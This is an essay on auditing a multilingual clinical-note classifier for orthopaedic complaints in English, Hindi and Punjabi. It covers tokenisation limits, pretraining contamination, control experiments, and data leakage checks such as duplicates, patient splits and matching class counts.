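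In Punjabi the sentence is ਕਮਰ ਵਿੱਚ ਦਰਦ ਹੈ (*kamar vich dard hai*). Accent stripping removes one sign each from ਵਿੱਚ ("in") and ਹੈ ("is") but does not change ਕਮਰ ("lower back") or ਦਰਦ ("pain"). The result then depends on whether the vocabulary contains Gurmukhi letters.

BERT's vocabulary probably lacks most Gurmukhi letters. Punjabi is not among the languages for which Blevins and Zettlemoyer counted unknown tokens. It is also missing from their list of languages with at least 10,000 tokens in any of the English pretraining collections they examined, so whoever compiled BERT's vocabulary had little Gurmukhi text to draw from. The vocabulary is a public text file, so searching it for the letters would settle the matter in a few minutes.

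If the letters are missing from its vocabulary, the encoder receives four unknown tokens. A four-word note about a painful hip would produce the same four tokens. The encoder could use only the number of words, the position of the punctuation, and any digits or Latin letters in a Gurmukhi note.

A tester can calculate how much this matters without training a model. Any classifier must give the same label to notes that produce identical tokens. If ten notes share one sequence of tokens, and four are spinal, three hip and three bone, a classifier using this tokeniser can label at most four correctly. Adding up the largest label count in each such group and dividing by the total number of notes gives a ceiling on accuracy. A published score above that ceiling cannot have come from this tokeniser. However, a high ceiling does not show that the tokens preserve clinical meaning, because notes may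 differ in their tokens only through a date or a word count.

This makes DistilBERT's Punjabi score more puzzling than its Hindi score. The two are almost equal, at about 0.8, but an encoder that lost most Punjabi words should do much worse in Punjabi. At least three explanations are possible, and they have very different implications.

The notes may contain enough text in Latin letters for the encoder to classify them. Ali and colleagues write that Hindi and Punjabi clinical records often mix scripts and transliterate terms. An English abbreviation such as "L4-L5", which names a disc in the lower spine, would pass through the tokeniser intact, and it is good evidence for the spinal label. The team also normalised scripts when preparing the data. If this step wrote Punjabi words in Latin letters, the encoder would have received them all.

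Alternatively, the team may have used a different version of DistilBERT. They describe the model as English-centric and distilled from BERT but do not name the version. Keras' *DistilBertTokenizer class* lists an English uncased version with 66 million weights. There is also a multilingual cased version, which AnanthZeke adapted further in *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-indic_glue*. AnanthZeke's model file is 539 megabytes, or about 135 million weights at four bytes each, so the team could identify their version from the size of their own file. If they used the multilingual version, that would explain most of the puzzle, and "English-centric" would be the wrong description.

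The remaining possibility is that length, digits or punctuation predict the label in this dataset, which would be a crude shortcut. This possibility deserves serious attention only after someone has looked at the tokens, because the other explanations take less work to check.

### Foreign text in English pretraining data

An encoder can also learn some of a foreign language from text accidentally included in its pretraining data. Developers call a collection of text English when nearly all of it is English, but in a collection of billions of words, even a small fraction is a lot of foreign text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language-identification program on every line of several such collections, then read 200 of the lines labeled non-English in each to check the program's accuracy. They conclude that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual.

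BERT was accidentally pretrained on a very small amount of Hindi. The program found about 6,700 Hindi tokens in its pretraining data, roughly the length of a short story, compared with 2.8 billion English tokens. RoBERTa, a later English encoder pretrained on far more web text, had about 1.6 million Hindi tokens.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then fine-tuned both encoders to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Across about fifty languages, the encoders tended to be more accurate in languages that appeared more in their pretraining data, with rank correlations of 0.51 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for BERT. They note that the obvious follow-up, retraining the encoders on verified English text, would require filtering that is close to impossible to do well enough at that scale.

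Their tables also suggest that after fine-tuning, unknown tokens matter more to BERT than the amount of foreign text does. These are five of the languages written in other scripts:

| Language | BERT's unknown tokens | Tokens in BERT's pretraining data | Tokens in RoBERTa's pretraining data | BERT's tagging accuracy | RoBERTa's tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.02% | 18,000 | 1,000,000 | 97.3% | 97.1% |
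| Greek | 0.36% | 16,000 | 170,000 | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| Arabic | 0.60% | 5,300 | 250,000 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Hindi | 12.06% | 6,700 | 1,600,000 | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| Korean | 59.65% | about 3,000 | 219,000 | 47.8% | 91.5% |

RoBERTa's tokeniser never produces unknown tokens because it can fall back on single bytes. In Russian, Greek and Arabic, where BERT also has few unknown tokens, the two encoders perform about equally well, even though RoBERTa's training data contained ten to more than fifty times as much text in those languages. BERT does worse than RoBERTa in Hindi and very badly in Korean. Contamination is a weak explanation for DistilBERT's Hindi score, because BERT, the model it was distilled from, was trained on very little Hindi text and tags Hindi badly.

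Fine-tuned BERT tags Hindi words so badly that it does worse than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag, which gets 89.4% right. How can a descendant of BERT do well on Hindi notes?

### Fine-tuning on words stripped of their meaning

Sorting notes into six classes probably requires much less of an encoder than tagging every word. If the letters क-म-र often appear in notes labelled spinal, fine-tuning adjusts the weights until this string raises the spinal score, even if the encoder had not previously learned what the string means. Hundreds of examples per label provide plenty of opportunities to learn the association.

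In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) replaced every word in English datasets with another word from the same dataset, with each word always getting the same substitute. "The worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". They fine-tuned English BERT on the scrambled training texts and tested it on test texts scrambled in the same way. The meaning BERT had learned for each word in pretraining was now wrong, and it could learn the new one only from the labels.

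In one version, they swapped words of similar frequency that split into the same number of tokens. In the other, they paired words at random. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the ordinary English texts. The scores are macro-F1 for sentiment, F1 for names and accuracy for the rest:

| Task | BERT, ordinary English | BERT, similar-frequency swaps | BERT, random swaps | LSTM, ordinary English | Guessing |
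|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Part of speech of each word | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

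On all four classification tasks, BERT did better on gibberish than the LSTM did on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues also checked that they had not merely swapped synonyms, such as "good" for "great". A word-count classifier trained on ordinary English did far worse on the gibberish, so the swaps had broken the link between words and labels.

The last two tasks are sequence labelling, in which the model labels each word instead of the whole text, and the damage was greater there. With similar-frequency swaps, part-of-speech errors rose nearly fivefold, from 3% to 14%, while errors on the question task only doubled, from 9% to 18%. Wu and colleagues suggest that sequence labelling depends more on the identity of individual words. A classifier can ignore a word it has not seen before if the text has enough familiar ones, but a tagger has to label that word too. BERT can usually fall back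 on what it learned about a rare surname in pretraining, but that doesn't help in scrambled English, where the surname could stand for any word.

They then repeated the training with BERT's weights set to random values. Pretrained networks beat random ones on the classification tasks at every depth they tried, and by more in deeper networks. The difference was small on sequence labelling. So pretraining helps a classifier even when all the word meanings are wrong, presumably because it leaves the later layers good at combining any tokens.

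These results may not transfer directly to the orthopaedic notes. Three of the four classification tasks compare two sentences, and words shared by both are still shared after scrambling, so the model can use the overlap without knowing what the words mean. The sentiment task is the closest match to classifying a clinical note. BERT kept most of its advantage over guessing on that task, but it had 159,000 training phrases, while the controlled orthopaedic set has 4,200 training notes per language, or 700 per label.

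Scrambled English also keeps English word order and never produces an unknown token, whereas Hindi puts its verbs last and a quarter of its words become unknown tokens. On the other hand, complaints about six parts of orthopaedics may be more repetitive than film reviews. The experiment makes it plausible that an English encoder could learn to classify Hindi notes from the labels alone, but we cannot infer from it how high the score should be.

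### English medical pretraining on Spanish records

*CLIN-X* (Lange, Adel and colleagues, 2021) compares encoders fine-tuned to find terms such as tumours, drugs and occupations in Spanish medical texts. English BERT averaged an F1 of 77.8 out of 100 over five tasks, and ClinicalBERT, an English encoder pretrained further on hospital notes, averaged 76.9. BETO, a Spanish encoder with no medical specialisation, averaged 83.9.

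Additional medical pretraining raised ClinicalBERT's score 0.4 points above BERT's on English tasks, but in Spanish ClinicalBERT scored 0.8 points below BERT. There is no sign here that English medical knowledge carried over. The score of 77, which is high for an encoder meant for English, seems to have come from the Spanish labels and whatever general Spanish ability BERT already had.

The gap also varied widely by task. ClinicalBERT came within 2.2 points of BETO at finding personal details that have to be removed from records, such as names and dates, but fell 13.5 points behind at finding occupations. Dates look much the same in any European language, but a model has to recognise a job title as a word. Spanish is also an easy case, since it uses the Latin alphabet and English BERT produces almost no unknown tokens in it.

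### Writing the notes in code

The scrambling experiment is easy to repeat on clinical notes. A tester replaces each distinct word with another chosen at random, using the same replacements in the training, validation and test notes and leaving numbers and punctuation unchanged. The tester then fine-tunes the encoder again on the scrambled notes and compares the new score with the original, preferably repeating the test with several sets of random replacements.

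If the score hardly changes, the word meanings learned in pretraining contributed little, as expected for an English encoder on Hindi notes. This does not mean that the model relies on a shortcut. The code that replaces "hip pain" predicts the hip label just as well as the original words did, and a model that uses it is still following clinical content, even though it learned the connection entirely from the labels. The test shows where the model's ability came from but does not establish whether the cue is sound.

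A large fall in score when words are replaced with codes suggests that pretraining supplied useful meanings, but the codes also remove spelling. The Hindi words for "leg" and "legs" share most of their letters, but their codes look unrelated, so the model has to learn each one separately. Consistently replacing individual letters instead of whole words would help separate the two effects, because related words would still look alike.

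The English notes are a useful control. If an encoder uses what it learned about English, its score should drop more on them than on the Hindi or Punjabi notes. If the score drops equally little in all three languages, then even the English score depends little on what the encoder learned about English.

If the tokeniser turns Punjabi words written in Gurmukhi into unknown tokens, replacing them with arbitrary English words gives the encoder information it never had, and the score may even rise. A rise would show that the original model had been working without most of the words. If the score stayed level, length, digits or Latin fragments would already be predicting the label about as well as the words could.

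### Starting from random weights

Another test trains the same encoder on the same notes and labels, but starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones. If it scores as well as the pretrained encoder, the dataset alone is enough to learn the task, and the score is not evidence that the pretrained encoder used multilingual or medical knowledge.

If an encoder does much worse when its weights start out random, pretraining helped, but perhaps only in the general way that it helped BERT with scrambled English. If the encoder does well on coded notes with pretraining and badly without it, it has benefited from pretraining without needing the meanings of the words.

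The main mistake to avoid when comparing a randomly initialized network with a pretrained one is stopping training too soon, because the random network needs much more of it. Wu and colleagues trained theirs for up to 500 passes over the data, and up to 5,000 on the smallest dataset. After only a few passes, a random network would probably perform very poorly, which would make pretraining seem more valuable than it is.

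A related test keeps the pretrained weights but freezes them, so that training adjusts only the small added layer. The Hindi tagging results of Blevins and Zettlemoyer illustrate how much fine-tuning can hide:

| Encoder | Accuracy with frozen weights | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 68.7% | 83.6% |
| RoBERTa | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 95.5% | 97.4% |

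RoBERTa is 18 points behind XLM-RoBERTa with frozen weights but only three points behind after fine-tuning. Looking only at the fine-tuned scores in the right-hand column could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that an English encoder handles Hindi nearly as well as a multilingual one. If DistilBERT dropped to near chance with frozen weights while XLM-RoBERTa did not, fine-tuning would likewise explain their similar scores on the Hindi notes.

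However, a low frozen score may underestimate the encoder's usefulness if the tester tries only the last layer. Wu and colleagues found that vectors from BERT's earlier layers often worked better than those from the last one.

### Plotting the score against the number of labels

Fine-tuning can make up for an encoder's missing knowledge only if there are enough labeled notes. A tester can therefore train on 10, 50, 100 and 700 notes per label and plot the test score for each amount. An encoder that already represents Hindi symptoms usefully should do fairly well with few notes, while one that has to learn every string from scratch should score low at first and need many more notes to catch up.

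Lange and colleagues saw this kind of catching up when they trained their own clinical encoder to find occupations in Spanish texts. With 250 labelled sentences, it reached an F1 of 14.0, or 61.3 if they had first trained it on a closely related task from the same collection of documents. With all 51,350 sentences, the two versions scored 81.7 and 81.9. Anyone comparing only the final scores would miss the early gap. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since they took the first 250 sentences without shuffling, and these may have contained few occupations.

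*ClinicalEncoder26AM* (Remy, 2026) compares an encoder given extra clinical training with the multilingual encoder it was built from. Both learned to mark symptoms, disorders and procedures in seven European languages. The clinical version's training loss fell faster, but the gap narrowed towards the end. Remy takes this as evidence that the clinical version needs less data. But the curve tracks progress through a single training run, and training loss doesn't measure performance on unseen texts, so separate runs on smaller sets of labels would be better evidence.

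For the orthopaedic notes, the most informative comparison would be between DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa in Hindi. If XLM-RoBERTa is far ahead with 50 notes per label but the two are level with 700, DistilBERT's final score reflects the size of the training set. If their scores are already close with 50, either DistilBERT represents Hindi better than its pretraining would suggest, or both encoders are using simple patterns that don't require understanding Hindi.

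Small samples vary a lot, so each point on the curve needs several random draws. Validation notes also count as labels, so a tester who trains on 60 notes and uses 900 others to pick the best version has used 960. Above all, a high score from few labels does not by itself show understanding, since 50 notes may be enough to learn a template heading. A curve for an encoder with random weights helps check for this. If that encoder also does well with 50 notes per label, the cue must be very simple.

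## Checking the dataset for leakage, translation and over-cleaning

To prepare a dataset, researchers collect notes, remove duplicates, drop poor records, settle the labels, sometimes add artificial examples, draw a sample and split it. Each of these steps can make the task easier, which raises the score without improving the model. An auditor can check some steps by reading the paper closely and counting, but checking others requires the notes themselves.

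### Collection

The audit starts by checking who wrote the notes, where, and in what script. For the orthopaedic notes, this is unclear. The study has 45,000 notes in Gurmukhi and 45,000 in Devanagari from a Pakistani hospital, but both are scripts of India. People in Pakistan usually write Punjabi in Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script, and use Urdu rather than Hindi. Ali and colleagues mention a collaboration with Indian hospitals but state that the notes came from the Pakistani hospital's own records.

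One possible explanation is that a program converted Urdu notes into Devanagari and Shahmukhi notes into Gurmukhi, since everyday Urdu and Hindi are very similar when spoken. This would not count as translation from English, which the team rules out. The Arabic script omits most short vowels, so such programs often rely on dictionaries and could also standardise the spelling. Uniform spelling makes words easier for a classifier to learn. Checking a few original records would show whether this happened.

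### Duplicates

Doctors often paste text from earlier notes, so hospital records contain a lot of duplicated text. If a test note has a copy in the training set, a model can label it correctly just by recognising the text.

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash, a short code computed from the content. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* recommends hashing the recordings instead of trusting file names, and then splitting by patient. Without hashing, several networks reached 100% accuracy.

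Near-duplicates are harder to check for, because the auditor has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) measures how many words a test item shares with a training item. The film reviews "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" get the maximum score of 100, although their meanings are opposite. High overlap doesn't always reveal the correct label, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs.

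Ali and colleagues removed exact and near-duplicates but don't say how similar two complaints had to be to count as near-duplicates. This threshold matters a lot for short complaints. "Pain in left hip for three days" and "pain in right hip for five days" might be one patient's copied note or two patients' separate notes. A threshold that removes more copies can also delete more genuine complaints.

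An auditor with access to the notes can find the most similar training note for each test note and plot accuracy against similarity. Accuracy normally rises somewhat with similarity, since typical notes are easier to classify. But if the model is right on 95% of the test notes that have a near-copy in the training set and only 50% of the others, near-copies probably account for much of the score.

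### Dropped notes

Removing difficult notes from a test set raises any model's score. Lanz and Pecina (2025) measured this effect incidentally in *When Multilingual Models Compete with Monolingual Domain-Specific Models in Clinical Question Answering*. They used emrQA, a dataset of questions about English hospital reports in which the model has to mark the passage that answers each question. They machine-translated it into six languages and, in each language, dropped the 15% of test questions whose answers were hardest to locate in the translation. They then kept only the questions that remained in every language, about 63% of the total.

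Scores on the English questions also rose, although nobody had translated the English text. On medication questions, multilingual BERT marked exactly the right passage 34.6% of the time, up from 32.7%. All eight model versions tested gained between 1.7 and 2.1 points. The dropped questions must have been harder on average, though Lanz and Pecina note that some may have had wrong answers in the original dataset.

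Two points is a small gain, but that filter targeted translation problems rather than difficult notes. The orthopaedic team removed low-information notes directly, so its filter could have a larger effect. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the 45,000 remaining notes in one language and would have been right on 50% of the 15,000 removed notes. Its accuracy on all 60,000 would be 72.5%. The true effect is unknown, partly because some of the removed notes were duplicates. The team could measure it by scoring the models on the removed notes separately. In future work, it would be better to filter only the training notes.

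The filter also makes the "unknown" label hard to interpret. This label is for notes with too little evidence, but the team removed notes with too little information. It isn't clear what separates the "unknown" notes the team kept from the ones it removed. In Hindi, "unknown" is DistilBERT's best class, with an F1 of 0.838, which is surprising for a class defined by missing evidence. A stock phrase such as "details not available" would explain the score, and reading fifty of the notes would show whether they share one.

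### Labels that come from the text

Ali and colleagues had physicians resolve ambiguous labels by comparing the symptom descriptions with the definitions of the six categories. The physicians therefore based at least some labels on the same words that the encoder receives. If a physician labels a note "hip" because it contains "pain in the hip", a model can reproduce the label by matching words to categories.

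Relying on those words is not a shortcut as defined here, because they justify the label, but it is not diagnosis either. Pain felt in the hip sometimes comes from the lower back, so a label based on a scan might be "spinal" when a label based on the note would be "hip". A score against labels from the text measures how well the model sorts complaints. Measuring more than that requires labels from an independent source, such as imaging or the final diagnosis.

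Notes can also contain phrases that reveal a later decision. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes a system that, before training, masks such phrases about discharge and its timing. The researchers derived the masking patterns from the training notes alone, so the test notes could not influence them. In orthopaedic notes, the equivalent would be "referred to the spine clinic". An auditor can search for such phrases and count how often each label's name appears in the notes with that label.

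### Augmentation before the split

Researchers often balance a dataset by oversampling, which means copying or slightly altering examples from the rare classes. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers childhood appendicitis, warns against oversampling before the split.

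*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* measures the damage on text. The task was to sort long social media posts into six mental health classes. In one version, the researchers cut the posts into chunks and oversampled the rare classes before splitting. In the other, they used an order that kept related chunks from leaking into the test set. These are the macro-F1 scores:

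| Model | Chunking and oversampling before the split | Leakage-safe order |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, gained little from the leak. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can memorise individual examples, gained 0.29. The leak therefore made XGBoost seem far ahead when all three models were really within 0.04 of one another. A large fine-tuned encoder can also memorise examples, so a leak may affect it more like XGBoost than logistic regression.

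In the first preprint, Ali and colleagues describe DistilBERT's input as "augmented patient text" without explaining the augmentation. The wording may just be loose, since their list of processing steps doesn't include augmentation. The controlled set didn't need any either, because even the smallest class had 1,089 notes from which to draw 1,000. Still, the team should say what "augmented" means and whether any augmentation came before the split.

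### Splitting by record or by patient

Ali and colleagues split their data by record, assigning each note to training, validation or testing separately, so two notes on the same patient can end up in different sets. If 70% of all notes go into training and a patient has k notes, one of which is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.3^(k−1). That is 70% for a patient with two notes and 91% for one with three.

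Removing duplicates does not solve this problem, because two notes on the same patient can differ. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain tumour scans with 3,064 images from 233 patients. The researchers could trace 201 images to a patient in one widely used test set built partly from this collection. For 192 of these (95.5%), the training set had another image of the same patient.

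When the same patients appear in the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows this with recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. The researchers trained a classifier only to identify the person, without any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of the person it predicted. With recordings of the same people in both sets, this gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for depression.

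The size of the inflation varies a great deal. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance* also compares the two kinds of split for an ordinary depression classifier. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) does so for leukaemia images, and *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* reports a comparison by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans:

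| Data | Measure | Same person on both sides | Each person on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's disease | Accuracy | 94% | 66% |
| Brain activity, depression | AUROC | 0.9996 | 0.939 |
| Blood cell images, leukaemia | AUROC | 0.920 | 0.880 |

Leakage can inflate scores by very different amounts, even across datasets of the same kind of image. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) examines tissue scans made with optical coherence tomography. Careless splitting raised the correlation between predicted and true labels by 0.43 in one dataset but only by 0.07 in another.

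Leakage may inflate scores less for clinical notes than for images, although the evidence is thin. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes from primary care (8.3%) came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those 18 raised the F1 scores by 0.5 to 2 points. With so few notes, this could be chance, or the 18 may have been unusually hard. Leakage that affects 8.3% of test notes cannot raise accuracy by more than 8.3 points, so an auditor should calculate the affected share first.

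For the orthopaedic notes, nobody outside the hospital can work it out, because the team kept only the text, the language and the label to protect privacy. This also makes it impossible to split the data by patient, unless the hospital goes back to its records and gives each patient an arbitrary number.

Any leakage in the controlled set would be uneven across classes, because the team drew 1,000 of the 24,245 English hip notes but 1,000 of the 1,089 English "unknown" notes. If a patient has two notes under the same label and one is in the controlled test set, the chance that the other is in the controlled training set is about 3% for hip and 64% for "unknown". If leakage were driving the scores, the rarest classes should score best. With DistilBERT, the two rarest classes do score best in English, but in Hindi the second rarest class, spinal, scores worst. This is weak evidence against leakage,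 since there are only six classes per language.

The controlled set is also a subset of the natural-prevalence set. If the team split each set into training and test notes independently, about 70% of the controlled test notes would also be in the natural-prevalence training data. A model trained on one set should not be tested on the other until the overlap is removed.

### Translated and synthetic notes

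Translation can make notes more uniform than the ones doctors write. *MultiGraSCCo* (Baroud, Otto et al., 2026) started from GraSCCo, a set of 63 German clinical texts. GraSCCo's makers had altered the texts so heavily that anyone may use them, and had added typing errors to imitate real notes. Baroud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to correct the errors and write out the abbreviations, then to translate the texts into nine languages. Bilingual medical professionals and students rated the quality 6.3 out of 7.

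These translations are good but not typical of real notes, as Baroud and colleagues acknowledge. They lack the usual typing errors and abbreviations, and in Arabic the model used Latin medical terms where Arabic speakers more often use Arabic ones. A classifier trained on such texts could do well on translated test notes but fail on real Arabic notes, because it had learned the wrong words. Translation can also strengthen label cues. If three doctors write "hip pain", "sore hip" and "coxalgia", a program may translate all three into the same Hindi phrase, leaving the classifier one phrase to learn instead of three.

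But translation does not always make a task easier. Lanz and Pecina found that their translation program sometimes invented text when a passage was full of abbreviations and figures. They reduced the problem by adding "Based on medical reports." to each passage before translation and deleting the translated sentence afterwards. To check the result, they located each answer in the translation and mapped it back to the English report. For medication questions, they recovered the exact original passage 73% of the time from Spanish but only 42% from Greek. Multilingual BERT also did better in Spanish than in Greek, getting 28.7% and 17.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 32.7% in English.

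A more serious risk is that the same case appears in the training set in one language and in the test set in another. A search for matching text will not find it, because the two versions may not share a single word, but the overlap can still raise a multilingual encoder's score. When Lanz and Pecina trained multilingual BERT on only the six translations, it did about as well on English medication questions as when they trained it on the English originals (an F1 of 75.9 against 75.3). What the encoder learned in one language carried over to another, so facts about a particular test case probably would too.

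Numbering each case before translating it, and keeping all its versions on the same side of the train-test split, prevents leakage between translations. Lanz and Pecina split their data by report and could compare identical test questions across languages, which suggests that they kept the versions together. Baroud and colleagues split theirs by sentence, with 65% for training, so sentences from one patient's letter can be on both sides. Their task is to find personal details, and a name in a test sentence may already have appeared in training.

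They also trained on German and a second language together, but did not state whether a German sentence and its translation were always kept in the same split. If the two languages were split independently, 65% of the translated test sentences would have their German original in the training data. This overlap might matter less than the figure suggests, because GPT-4.1 gave people and places new names in each language, so the German sentence would reveal where a name occurs but not the name itself.

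### The matching class counts

Ali and colleagues write that doctors wrote the Hindi and Punjabi notes in those languages and that nobody translated them from English. The class counts in the natural-prevalence set are hard to square with three independent sets of notes:

| Label | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | 1,284 | 1,176 | 25,393 |
| Musculoskeletal | **8,236** | **8,236** | 6,116 |
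| Bone | **6,112** | 6,133 | **6,112** |
| Hip | 24,245 | 24,267 | 2,120 |
| Other | **4,013** | 4,051 | **4,013** |
| Unknown | 1,089 | 1,137 | 1,246 |
| Total | 44,979 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

English and Hindi have the same number of musculoskeletal notes, and English and Punjabi have the same numbers of bone and "other" notes. Even if a label were equally common in two languages, independent samples of 45,000 notes would match exactly only about once in 200 to 300 tries for classes of this size. The table has 18 pairs of counts to compare, so a single match could well be chance. By a rough calculation, three or more matches would occur by chance in about one in 8,000 such tables.

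The Punjabi musculoskeletal and hip notes also add up to 8,236, the number of musculoskeletal notes in each of the other two languages. This suggests that all three sets may have come from one list of cases, with 2,120 of them moved to "hip" in the Punjabi version. It is weaker evidence than the direct matches, because there are hundreds of possible sums to compare and one could match by chance.

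The matching counts are unexplained and do not prove that anyone copied or translated notes. The totals of exactly 45,000 suggest that the team cut the data to a target size. If they also cut some classes to the size of the same class in another language, the counts would match without any shared cases. Doctors might also have recorded some visits in two languages, or someone may have made a mistake when filling in the table.

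A search for duplicates across languages would show whether the sets share cases. The quickest method relies on file order. If the Hindi notes are translations, row 500 of the Hindi file may describe the same patient as row 500 of the English file. The auditor compares ages, durations and other numbers between rows in the same position, then shifts one file by a few hundred rows and compares again. If many more numbers matched before the shift than after it, that would suggest the sets share cases.

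If the files are in different orders, the auditor can match notes with a multilingual encoder trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. For each Hindi note, a program finds the English note with the closest vector. Short complaints resemble one another, so some close pairs will turn up by chance. The auditor can estimate how many by running the same search against English orthopaedic notes from an unrelated hospital. If most of the 8,236 Hindi musculoskeletal notes have a one-to-one partner in the English set and few have one in the unrelated notes, the sets share cases. A bilingual physician should read a sample of the pairs to confirm the overlap.

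Shared cases would matter most in the natural-prevalence set. If a case had a version in each language, there would be a 91% chance that at least one other version of a test note was in the training data. But this would not explain DistilBERT's results well, because an encoder that hardly connects Hindi words with English ones gains little from an English copy of a Hindi test note, apart from any numbers or abbreviations they share. XLM-RoBERTa and IndicBERT-HPA could gain more.

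### Why the Hindi notes may be easier

All five encoders score higher in Hindi than in English on the controlled set, which suggests that the Hindi notes are easier. The gap in macro-F1 ranges from 0.04 for IndicBERT-HPA to 0.15 for XLM-RoBERTa.

The pattern is weaker in the natural-prevalence set, where only three of the five encoders score higher in Hindi and IndicBERT scores 0.12 higher in English. Class frequencies are nearly the same in the two languages, so they cannot explain the change. The larger training set might explain it, since the encoders had about 31,500 notes per language instead of 4,200. If the English notes are more varied, a model would need more of them to reach the same score. This is a guess, and the errors in the published tables make it less certain.

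Several of the checks above can test where the Hindi lead comes from. An auditor can compare how often Hindi and English test notes have a near-duplicate in the training set, and how often they contain the name of their label. If the Hindi lead disappears among test notes without a near-duplicate, repetition explains the lead.

Translating the notes could separate the effect of language from that of content. The auditor machine-translates the Hindi notes into English, and the English notes into Hindi and back, so that both sets have been through translation. The auditor then fine-tunes the same English encoder on each set. If the notes originally in Hindi are still easier to classify, the reason is what they describe or how the team labelled them, not the Hindi language or its script.

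## Measuring how well language, hospital and other attributes predict the label

A note has many attributes besides its clinical content, including its language, hospital, department, author and date. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it is correlated with the label and the model can detect it in the text. For example, a model cannot use a surgeon's identity if the surgeon sees most of the spinal patients but writes exactly like everyone else. Recognising a surgeon's distinctive style also does not help the model predict the label if that surgeon sees the same mix of patients as everyone else. An audit therefore has to measure both how well each attribute predicts the label and how well the attribute can be predicted from the text.

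In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) use linear regression to show how the two links combine. Suppose the correct score is y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z, where x is a text feature, such as the presence of a word, and z is an attribute, such as the hospital. Suppose also that the word partly predicts the hospital, so that z = δ₀ + δ₁x. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that a model trained only on the text will give the word a weight of β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁.

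The error, β₂δ₁, is the strength of the link between hospital and label multiplied by the strength of the link between hospital and word, so it is zero if either link is zero. A fine-tuned encoder, though not a linear regression, can also use an attribute only if both links exist.

### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT is a method for measuring the link between an attribute and the label, and the link between the attribute and the text, before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls the first link "utility" and the second "detectability".

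Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, which is H(Y) − H(Y|A). H(Y) is the label's entropy, or uncertainty, which is 1 bit for two equally likely labels and 2.58 bits for six. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result to adjust for the entropies and the number of categories, since an attribute with many categories will match the labels somewhat by chance. Calculating utility requires only a table of labels and attributes.

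To measure detectability, the auditor uses a model that predicts the attribute instead of the diagnosis. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and has it predict the attribute for each note in the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the auditor calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes across all notes.

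A model may also predict the attribute indirectly, from text that reveals the label. If the hip clinic sees all the hip patients, a model can identify the clinic from the word "hip" without using the clinic's writing style. When the condition determines the text, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate attribute model for each label, so that differences between labels cannot help. They advise against this when the text determines the label, because the text and the attribute may then both influence the label. Looking at one label at a time can then create a correlation between text and attribute that does not otherwise exist. The orthopaedic notes fit both descriptions, since the patient's condition shaped the complaint and physicians then used the complaint to decide the label. An auditor should therefore calculate detectability both within each label and across all labels, and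 compare the results.

An attribute is a candidate shortcut if it scores high on both measures. These are some of the results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images, which the researchers sorted into malignant and benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
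| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Only the year and the image dimensions were both easy to detect and useful for predicting malignancy. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but useless for prediction, and age was useful but hard to detect. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have picked up some other trace of the original size. They suggest that size is a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic.

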